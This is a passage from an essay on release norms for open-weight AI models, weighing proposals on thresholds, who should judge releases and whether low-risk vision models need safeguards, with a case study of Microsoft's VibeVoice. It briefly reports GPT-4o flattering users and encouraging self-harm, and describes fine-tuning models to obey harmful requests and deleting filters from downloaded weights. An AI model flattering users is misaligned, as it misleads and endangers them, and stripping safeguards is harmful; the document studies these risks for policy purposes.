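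They expect most models to remain open and think many existing ones would count as low-risk. If a model exceeded a threshold but was valuable to science, approved researchers could download it or work with it in a closed environment. Medical researchers already use a similar system to get data from UK Biobank. If no tier was safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

Özcan and colleagues argue for common standards mainly because companies currently use their own. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability. The comparison shows that a cautious company can't do much alone if another publishes a similar model. The index doesn't measure help with weapons, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge,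 so R1 may not have been equally dangerous.

The proposal leaves the institutes to set the thresholds, which may be difficult. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, strictly requiring proof of safety would block almost any powerful model, so the standard would have to state how much evidence is enough.

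Zhang adds that developers often don't specify which attacker they have in mind when they test a model. He proposes describing the attacker by six attributes, including technical skill, money and available time. This would help with vision models too, because the result of a test depends on which attacker the testers imagine. A model that animates portraits may offer little to a professional film studio but a great deal to a teenager with a laptop.

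Thinking Machines, an AI company, used a more permissive test when it released two models in July 2026, Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. In Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company asks whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It looked for the answer in three ways:

1. Staff tested the models on dangerous subjects and ordinary misuse, including harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages.
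2. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release.
3. Staff trained versions of both models to obey harmful requests, then measured how much these versions could help with weapons and cyberattacks.

The company released the models because they did about as well as existing open-weight models on the dangerous tasks, even when they did not refuse. The company also considered whether the models' ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising them, would make harmful abilities easier to use. This is a thorough assessment of marginal risk, but it has the usual drawback that each release raises the baseline for judging the next one.

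### The case for wide openness

Defenders of open weights object to the assumption that developers should have to prove anything before they publish. The US government came close to this position in a report on powerful models with public weights. In it, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024), part of the Department of Commerce, recommended that the government watch for risks but not restrict the open-weight models then available.

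The agency found too little evidence to show either that restrictions on these models were warranted or that they never would be, and it did not conclude that the models were safe. It therefore wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on the results, while keeping the option to restrict some kinds of model later.

Companies made a stronger case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, immediately prompted the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter began with 25 signatories, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta. By early August it had 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and OpenAI, which had once held back GPT-2, was among them.

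The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they mainly argue that keeping models closed isn't a safe alternative. Closed models can also be stolen or misused, and can fail in ways outsiders don't notice. If society relies on a few of them, each is a single point of failure. Attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparable models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. With open weights, many independent teams can look for flaws and build protections. The signatories therefore want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

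Many of them also have a commercial interest in open weights, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. It is most persuasive for software security, where a defender who finds a flaw can fix it, and less persuasive for fake images of real people, who have nothing to fix. Partnership on AI described this difficulty years earlier. Security researchers privately warn the maker of faulty software before they publish, but realistic fake videos exploit human vision, which nobody can patch.

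Open weights do help some people defend against image misuse. The I2V-DETACH method, for example, depends on knowing how video generators work internally, which would be much harder to study without the weights. But some protections are justified even by the letter's own standard, because thousands of published deepfake models are a demonstrated harm. Black Forest Labs was one of the first signatories, and its non-commercial licence for a FLUX model requires a content filter or human review, which shows that a company can support open weights and still ask for safeguards.

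Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic wants the government to require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei doubts that defenders will always benefit as much as attackers. He fears that somebody might use a model to make a dangerous virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years. He thinks developers should test models for this risk before releasing them.

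| Proposal | Who decides | By what test | What a low-risk release needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Authors, with a separate review of risky papers | The size of the contribution and its likely consequences | A short statement that cites a fuller discussion |
| Liang and colleagues | The developer, on a board's advice | The merits and risks of each research proposal | No separate rule |
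| Tse and colleagues | The developer | Exposure to harm compared with society's resilience | Documentation, basic safety practices and attention to feedback; less if far below the frontier |
| Özcan and colleagues | Developers, using thresholds from safety institutes | Demonstrated safety | A risk assessment |
| Thinking Machines | The developer, with outside testers | Material risk beyond existing open-weight models | No separate rule |
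| NTIA | The developer, unless the government finds reason to act | Evidence of harm from monitoring | No restriction |
| *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* | The developer | Real and demonstrated harms | No restriction |

All of these proposals would let a developer publish the weights of a low-risk model. They differ mainly on what should happen when the risk is unknown. Özcan and colleagues would make the developer supply evidence before release, whereas NTIA would leave the weights available until the government had evidence to justify restricting them.

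### Who should judge

Developers know their models best and can act before release, so most of the proposals leave the decision to them. But developers also have incentives that can bias their judgment. Researchers gain citations from publishing, and companies gain customers. Partnership on AI warns that the bias can also favour secrecy, if a company protects its trade secrets and calls this responsibility. Even if nearly all developers judge well, a single careless release can make a dangerous model available to anyone.

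A conference has no stake in any particular model, and it can consult experts who didn't build the model. But it reviews only the work that authors submit, often after they have posted the weights, and a rejection from NeurIPS doesn't remove the model from the internet. Conferences can therefore make authors explain a release more easily than they can prevent one.

Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take down files and require users to identify themselves. They also see thousands of releases, including modified versions that the original developers never hear about. Tse and colleagues call these platforms the natural place for access controls after release. The choice of platform seems to matter, since nearly all the deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues counted were on Civitai and few were on Hugging Face. The difference may come from the platforms' rules or from the kinds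 of people who use them. Either way, an uploader rejected by one site can try another.

Only a state can bind developers, conferences and platforms alike, but it may have aims other than preventing misuse. In July 2026, the news site PPC Land described reports that parts of the US administration were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, a category defined by origin rather than capability. Governments are also poorly prepared to act on evidence of danger. Zhang points out that British and American bodies recognise restricting the release of weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

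For low-risk research models, the developer is the only practical judge, because no board or ministry could examine every classifier doctoral students upload. These bodies can check a sample of developers' judgements, or step in when somebody reports a problem, but only if developers have written down their reasons.

### Whether open weights need a lower threshold

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. Suppose people try to commit 1,000 frauds a year with a certain model, and that society is willing to tolerate 200. If a company hosts the model and stops 90% of the attempts, 100 succeed, and the model is acceptable. If the company publishes the weights, it can't stop any, so all 1,000 may succeed. The model's abilities are the same in both cases, but only the hosted version stays under the limit. (The numbers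 are invented.)

The conclusion depends on how well the company's controls work. If the company stops only 20% of attempts, 800 frauds succeed on its servers, and both versions are far over the limit. The signatories of the open letter could then fairly reply that the remedy is better protection for everyone, with no special rule for open weights. Tse and colleagues partly concede this, noting that customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safeguards by training it further through the company's service. They also think thresholds for open weights could rise over time if outside researchers find and fix enough problems.

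Still, a company can usually repair a hosted model's protections for all users at once, which it can't do for downloaded copies. This is a good reason for a lower threshold, though it doesn't show how much lower.

The dispute matters much less for low-risk models. If people would attempt only five minor frauds a year with a model, the total stays far below 200 however the developer releases it. A lower threshold mostly affects moderate-risk models, which a company could reasonably offer on its own servers but should hesitate to publish.

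### Whether these norms suit small vision models

Norms written for the most capable language models can be excessive for a small vision model. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is meant mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. Its minimum steps include setting limits on acceptable risk, having testers attack the model, and tracking risks that nobody can yet measure. These steps are sensible for a company spending millions on a chatbot, but they would be a waste of time for somebody building a model to sort pictures of galaxies. Identifying reasonably foreseeable misuses is the step that transfers best to small models, and it also takes the least effort.

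The same norms can also require too little. Zhang covers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The red lines that Tse and colleagues adopt also cover large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over AI. Neither list specifically covers a sexual image of one real person. A face-swapping model could therefore be far from any red line, and far less capable in general than the best language models, yet still be an excellent tool for harassment.

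In 2021, Partnership on AI suggested sorting research into risk levels, much as biologists do with laboratory work. It listed features that call for extra scrutiny, including the ability to impersonate people, the involvement of protected characteristics such as ethnicity, and applications that could infringe human rights. A small model can have any of these. A portrait animator can clearly be used to impersonate people, a classifier that guesses ethnicity involves a protected characteristic, and a person tracker may have applications that could infringe human rights.

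The list isn't a reliable test either. It also includes research that departs radically from common network designs, so an unusual but harmless galaxy classifier would get extra scrutiny. That scrutiny would take little time, though, if a reviewer could clear the classifier after reading one sentence about its ten output labels.

Developers could also adapt the newer frameworks by comparing a model with others that do the same job. A portrait animator that makes more convincing videos than any other is at the frontier for impersonation, even if it runs on a laptop and is far worse than the best language models at writing software.

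## Should low-risk releases carry safeguards anyway?

Suppose a research group has compared its model with others that do the same job and has good reason to call the misuse risk low. It could still add a filter, a restrictive licence or a request form, just in case. The argument that it doesn't have to rests on four premises:

1. Safeguards should be proportionate to risk.
2. Authors can recognise when their own model's risk is low.
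3. Safeguards cost users and science something.
4. The safeguards available for open-weight models prevent little misuse.

The four premises of the argument that low-risk releases need no safeguards are all roughly true, but each has exceptions, and together they support only a weaker conclusion.

### Proportion, and releases that nobody can undo

Few people dispute that safeguards should depend on risk. NeurIPS's *Code of Ethics* reserves its rule on safeguards for high-risk models and calls for stronger protection of more sensitive data. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 some of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. They think it would be a mistake to judge such different models by one standard.

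The best argument for adding safeguards anyway is that a release is permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company went back to an earlier one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month. On this view, authors who can't correct a mistake after release should add safeguards before it, even if they think a mistake is unlikely.

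Mistakes are more serious when a released model can't be recalled, but only if they could do real harm. A galaxy classifier, for example, doesn't need to be recallable. Adding a filter doesn't make a release less permanent, because developers can't improve the filter in copies that people already have. Developers who worry that they have misjudged the risk would do better to assess the model more carefully before release, or to let a small group use it first and watch for surprises.

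### Whether authors can recognise a low risk

Authors have an interest in publishing, and evidence from checklists suggests that many fill them out in a hurry. They gain little from overestimating their model's risk, so their mistakes are probably more often underestimates.

Uses also change after release. The speech model that animates a grey mask becomes more useful to a fraudster whenever somebody publishes a better program for turning the mask into a realistic face, and the model's developers may never hear of that program. The risk can fall over time too. A generator that is among the best this year will have better alternatives in two years, and misusers will then have little reason to choose it.

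For many models, authors can judge the risk without predicting what strangers will want or which other tools will exist. A network with ten output labels will still have ten next year unless somebody retrains it. Authors' judgement is less reliable when it depends on those predictions.

Authors who have overlooked a misuse of their model are unlikely to pick the filter that would stop it, so the chance that they have misjudged the risk is not by itself a reason to add a safeguard. It would help more to have someone else review their assessment, which requires the authors to write down their reasons.

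### What safeguards cost

Among safeguards, gated access has the best-documented drawbacks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, labelled 662 discussion threads about 38 popular language and multimodal models on Hugging Face. Permission to use a model came up in 85 threads, more than any other topic. Some people had waited days for access. One had been rejected after giving only a name and an affiliation, and suspected it was because of the words "independent researcher".

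The figure of 85 probably exaggerates the problem. Most of these threads were about Meta's Llama models, which made up nine of the 38. People who get access quickly also have no reason to post about it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* points out that users of gated models often only have to share their username and email address.

Access gates sometimes block apparently harmless vision research. Pearl-Ding, a student in China who wanted to reproduce VGGT-Omega's estimates of depth and camera position, describes being rejected automatically, without a specific reason (*Request for Reconsideration of VGGT-Omega Access for Academic Research*). A doctoral student who reconstructs ships in 3D made a similar appeal about the same model (cxz324, *Request for Reconsideration of VGGT-Omega Access*). VSVedeneev was refused SAM 3.1, a Meta model that outlines objects, after asking to use it on the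 spokes and rims of car wheels (*Request to Reconsider Rejected Access for Automotive Wheel Segmentation Research*). These are the applicants' own accounts, and the releasers may have had reasons they didn't give. But a gate that relies on applicants' descriptions of their purpose can't do much to stop applicants who lie.

Small obstacles to access add up when a study uses many models. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) compares 22 open-weight models. Anyone repeating the study has to accept custom licences for the models based on Llama and Gemma, and request access to several of them. If one request were refused, the replication would be incomplete.

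Missing weights hinder replication more than gated ones do. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 39% of the papers it examined, on models for data such as satellite images, came with no weights. If requiring safeguards led hesitant authors to withhold their weights, it would harm science more than request forms do. But a gate helps replication if the authors would otherwise have withheld the weights.

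Developers may also be unable to combine restrictive licences. Jewitt and colleagues built a tool that looks for a licence compatible with everything a program uses. It could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts between models and programs by suggesting another licence for the program. In the remaining cases it found no compatible licence, so the developer would have to replace the model. A group that adds a "research only" condition to a harmless depth estimator could therefore keep it out of a free navigation app for blind people.

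Filters sometimes block harmless pictures, and this matters more when the risk is low. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful pictures and 2% of harmless ones (all the numbers in this example are invented). The table shows what it does to 10,000 pictures from two generators.

| | Risky generator | Low-risk generator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pictures | 1,000 | 1 |
| Harmful pictures blocked | 900 | 0.9 on average |
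| Harmless pictures blocked | 180 | 200 |
| Share of blocked pictures that are harmless | 17% | More than 99% |

The same filter is useful on one generator and almost purely a nuisance on the other. It can also distort research, because a generator scores worse in a comparison if a filter has replaced some of its pictures with black squares. Few users seem to complain, as only two of the 662 threads were about content moderation. However, few of those models generate images, and people who run a model themselves can often turn its filter off.

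Routine safeguards may also take attention away from the releases that need it. If reviewers spent ten minutes checking the safeguards of each of 1,000 released models, 20 of which were risky, they would spend about 167 hours in total but only three hours and 20 minutes on the risky ones. In the same time, they could give each risky model more than eight hours. But they would first have to know which 20 to look at, and they can't find that out if people who release low-risk models write nothing about risk.

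### How little safeguards prevent

Anyone who has the weights can delete a separate filter, and licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes separate filters as potentially very valuable to release with a model. Even if they don't prevent much misuse, they can prevent some, because many people keep the default settings and someone acting on impulse may give up when the first attempt fails. This is a good reason to put a filter on a general image generator, but a weaker reason to put one on a low-risk model, since an impulsive user can't do much harm with it anyway.

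The complaint that safeguards burden researchers conflicts somewhat with the complaint that they are useless. If a misuser can delete a filter in a minute, so can a researcher whose pictures it wrongly blocks, and that researcher loses only a minute. Requiring manual approval for access is harder to get around, but it delays honest users for days. Opponents can't fairly combine the delays of manual approval with the ease of removing a filter, because these are problems with different safeguards.

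Some licences forbid users to remove a model's filter. Honest researchers obey this rule while misusers ignore it, so the filter mainly restricts people who were never going to do any harm.

### Microsoft's VibeVoice

Microsoft released the research model VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 and withdrew it later that year after people misused it, even though it had several safeguards. VibeVoice turns a script and a sample of each speaker's voice into a realistic conversation of up to 90 minutes, with up to four speakers. In *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 24 people rated recordings from six systems, and the larger version of VibeVoice got the highest average score.

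The researchers did not think the risk was low. They warned in their report that people could use synthetic speech for impersonation, fraud and disinformation. But they left it to users to avoid misleading uses, and said the model was for research and development only.

The original documentation survives in copies such as Jinstudio's *VibeVoice 1.5B*. Microsoft prohibited imitating anyone's voice without recorded consent. It built in an inaudible watermark and a spoken disclaimer that AI had made the recording, and it gave an email address for reports. It also listed logging requests to detect abuse, which can't cover people who run the model on their own computers. The team seems to have assumed that most users would respect the stated purpose and that the disclaimer and watermark would limit the damage from the others.

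Eleven days after releasing VibeVoice, Microsoft announced that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not describe these uses or say how common they were. Microsoft (2025) at first disabled the whole code repository until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible". No developer can make such use impossible once people have downloaded the model. In its current notice, Microsoft states only that it has removed the text-to-speech code (*VibeVoice*, 2025).

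The model remained available after the withdrawal. Microsoft's repository still links to the weights of the smaller version, and a VibeVoice page on Hugging Face offers the larger one in a format that works with a standard software library. But honest researchers lost the official code. *VibeVoice* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, still directs readers to the repository for that code.

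Microsoft took a different approach in December 2025, when it released a smaller model for real-time speech. Microsoft's *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B* reports that the release leaves out the component that converts a recording into the form the model needs to imitate a voice. Users choose from voices that Microsoft supplies, and anyone who wants another has to ask the team. The restriction targets impersonation and leaves most people with a working model, but somebody who wants to copy a voice can use the older release instead.

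VibeVoice's makers had identified the danger, so the case doesn't show a mistaken low-risk judgement. There seems to be no well-documented case of a research model whose makers called it low-risk and then withdrew it after misuse. This could mean that such mistakes are rare, or that small teams don't notice them. VibeVoice is better evidence of weak safeguards, because a research-only statement, a disclaimer and a watermark did not keep a voice-cloning model within its stated purpose for even two weeks. It also suggests that watching how a model is used after release is worthwhile, since Microsoft noticed the problem quickly and designed a later model differently.

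### The break-even calculation

Adding a safeguard to a model that seems low-risk means paying a small, certain cost for an unlikely benefit. The safeguard is worthwhile if

p × e × h > c

where p is the chance that the low-risk judgement is wrong, e is the share of the harm that the safeguard would prevent, h is the harm the release would add if the judgement is wrong, and c is the cost of the safeguard to authors and users together.

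Suppose that p is 2% and e is 10%. Then p × e is 0.002, so h must be more than 500 times c. Imagine 1,000 such releases, 20 of which the authors have misjudged. Preventing a tenth of the harm from those 20 models is worth as much as preventing all the harm from two, or 2h. Safeguards for all 1,000 releases add up to 1,000c, so 2h must be more than 1,000c.

The values of p and e are illustrative, because nobody has measured either. The table shows how many times larger than c the harm has to be for other values.

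| Chance that the judgement is wrong (p) | Safeguard prevents 1% of the harm | Prevents 10% | Prevents 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 2% | 5,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |

For example, a filter might take the authors 20 hours to add and test, and take 600 users ten minutes each. That is 120 hours, or €6,000 at €50 an hour. With p at 2% and e at 10%, the filter is worthwhile only if a misjudged release would do more than €3 million of harm. A tool for impersonating executives could plausibly do that much, but a depth estimator probably couldn't. Two sentences about the risk might take half an hour to write and cost €25. Even if they prevented only 1% of the harm, they would be worthwhile if a misjudged release would do more than €125,000 of harm.

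The result is only as good as the estimate of p. Someone who puts p at 2% when it is really 10% will set the level of harm that justifies a safeguard five times too high. e may also be lower than it looks, since a filter chosen for a foreseen misuse may do nothing to stop the unforeseen one that made the low-risk judgement wrong.

The calculation is also open to a moral objection. It adds up minutes lost by thousands of users and weighs them against harm to a person in a fake video, who gets nothing from the model. People who think that small inconveniences can't outweigh a serious injury to one person will want a safeguard at a much lower value of h, though they still need some reason to expect it to work.

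### No filter, no restriction, no explanation

People who say that a low-risk release needs no safeguards may mean that it needs no filter, no restriction on use, or no explanation. The four premises support some of these claims better than others.

Releasing low-risk models without a filter is the best-supported position. Most of them have no output worth blocking, and a filter is more burdensome than the alternatives and easy to remove. An exception is a technical measure that doesn't burden honest users, such as leaving out a sensitive label that nobody needs, which is worthwhile even if misuse is unlikely.

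Low-risk models are usually better released without binding restrictions. These restrictions rarely stop someone determined to misuse a model, and they make models harder to combine. Ai2 dropped them from its Dolma dataset after researchers asked for more flexibility. Releases should still include the statement of intended use that NeurIPS expects, because saying what a model is for restricts nobody and doesn't conflict with other licences.

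Low risk doesn't justify releasing a model without an explanation. Safeguards can be proportionate to risk only if somebody has assessed the risk, and an author who has done so can report the result in a few minutes. An explanation doesn't block harmless pictures, delay replication or depend on misusers' cooperation. Without one, readers can't check whether the authors can recognise a low risk. Under the NeurIPS Code, authors should communicate whether their approach could facilitate fraud, harassment or the impersonation of public figures, and the Code sets no minimum level of risk for this.

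### A reasoned judgement, a licence and a contact

A middle position is that a low-risk release owes users a short reasoned judgement, a licence and a contact for reports, but no filter. This is close to what Tse and colleagues ask for in their green zone. For an invented depth estimator, the whole text could be:

> This model estimates distances from a single photograph. It cannot identify people or generate realistic images, and its accuracy is similar to that of existing free models (Table 3). We release it under the Apache 2.0 licence for research on robot navigation. We have not tested it for use in vehicles. Please report problems or unexpected uses on this page's discussion board.

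A judgement that a model is low-risk should include at least one fact that a reader can check, such as the kind of output the model produces or how it compares with other models. An author who can't give such a fact hasn't yet shown that the risk is low, and should consider stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

The licence is mainly for honest users, who otherwise can't be sure that they may use the model. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* recommends that authors release weights under a named licence by the final version of the paper, or state what prevents them from doing so. It recommends this because researchers need the weights to compare models, a reason unrelated to misuse. Authors who follow this advice therefore already meet part of the middle position.

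A contact address helps with uses that nobody foresaw. If someone reports that a shop is using a crowd counter to follow individual customers, the authors can add a warning, take down the file or change the next version. But somebody has to read the messages, which is a burden for a group whose doctoral students leave after a few years. A shared address or the discussion board on the download page will last longer than one student's university email.

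The middle position is only for models with a defensible low-risk judgement. People misused VibeVoice despite its warning, licence, contact and other safeguards, but that doesn't show the position requires too little, because nobody could have written such a judgement for a realistic voice cloner. If authors wrongly apply the position to a risky model, others can at least dispute their stated reasons.

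Others will find it too much, because authors would soon paste the same three sentences into every release. This worry is reasonable, since published checklists contain empty justifications. Asking for a checkable fact makes it harder to reuse the same text, though a determined author could still write something true but irrelevant.

Supporters of routine safeguards also argue that a group that always adds a filter and a gate will know how to do it when it eventually builds something dangerous. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. The habit could just as easily teach people to attach a standard filter without asking what it is for. A group that writes down the worst thing someone could easily do with each model it releases gets practice at noticing danger, a skill it will need to choose the right filter.
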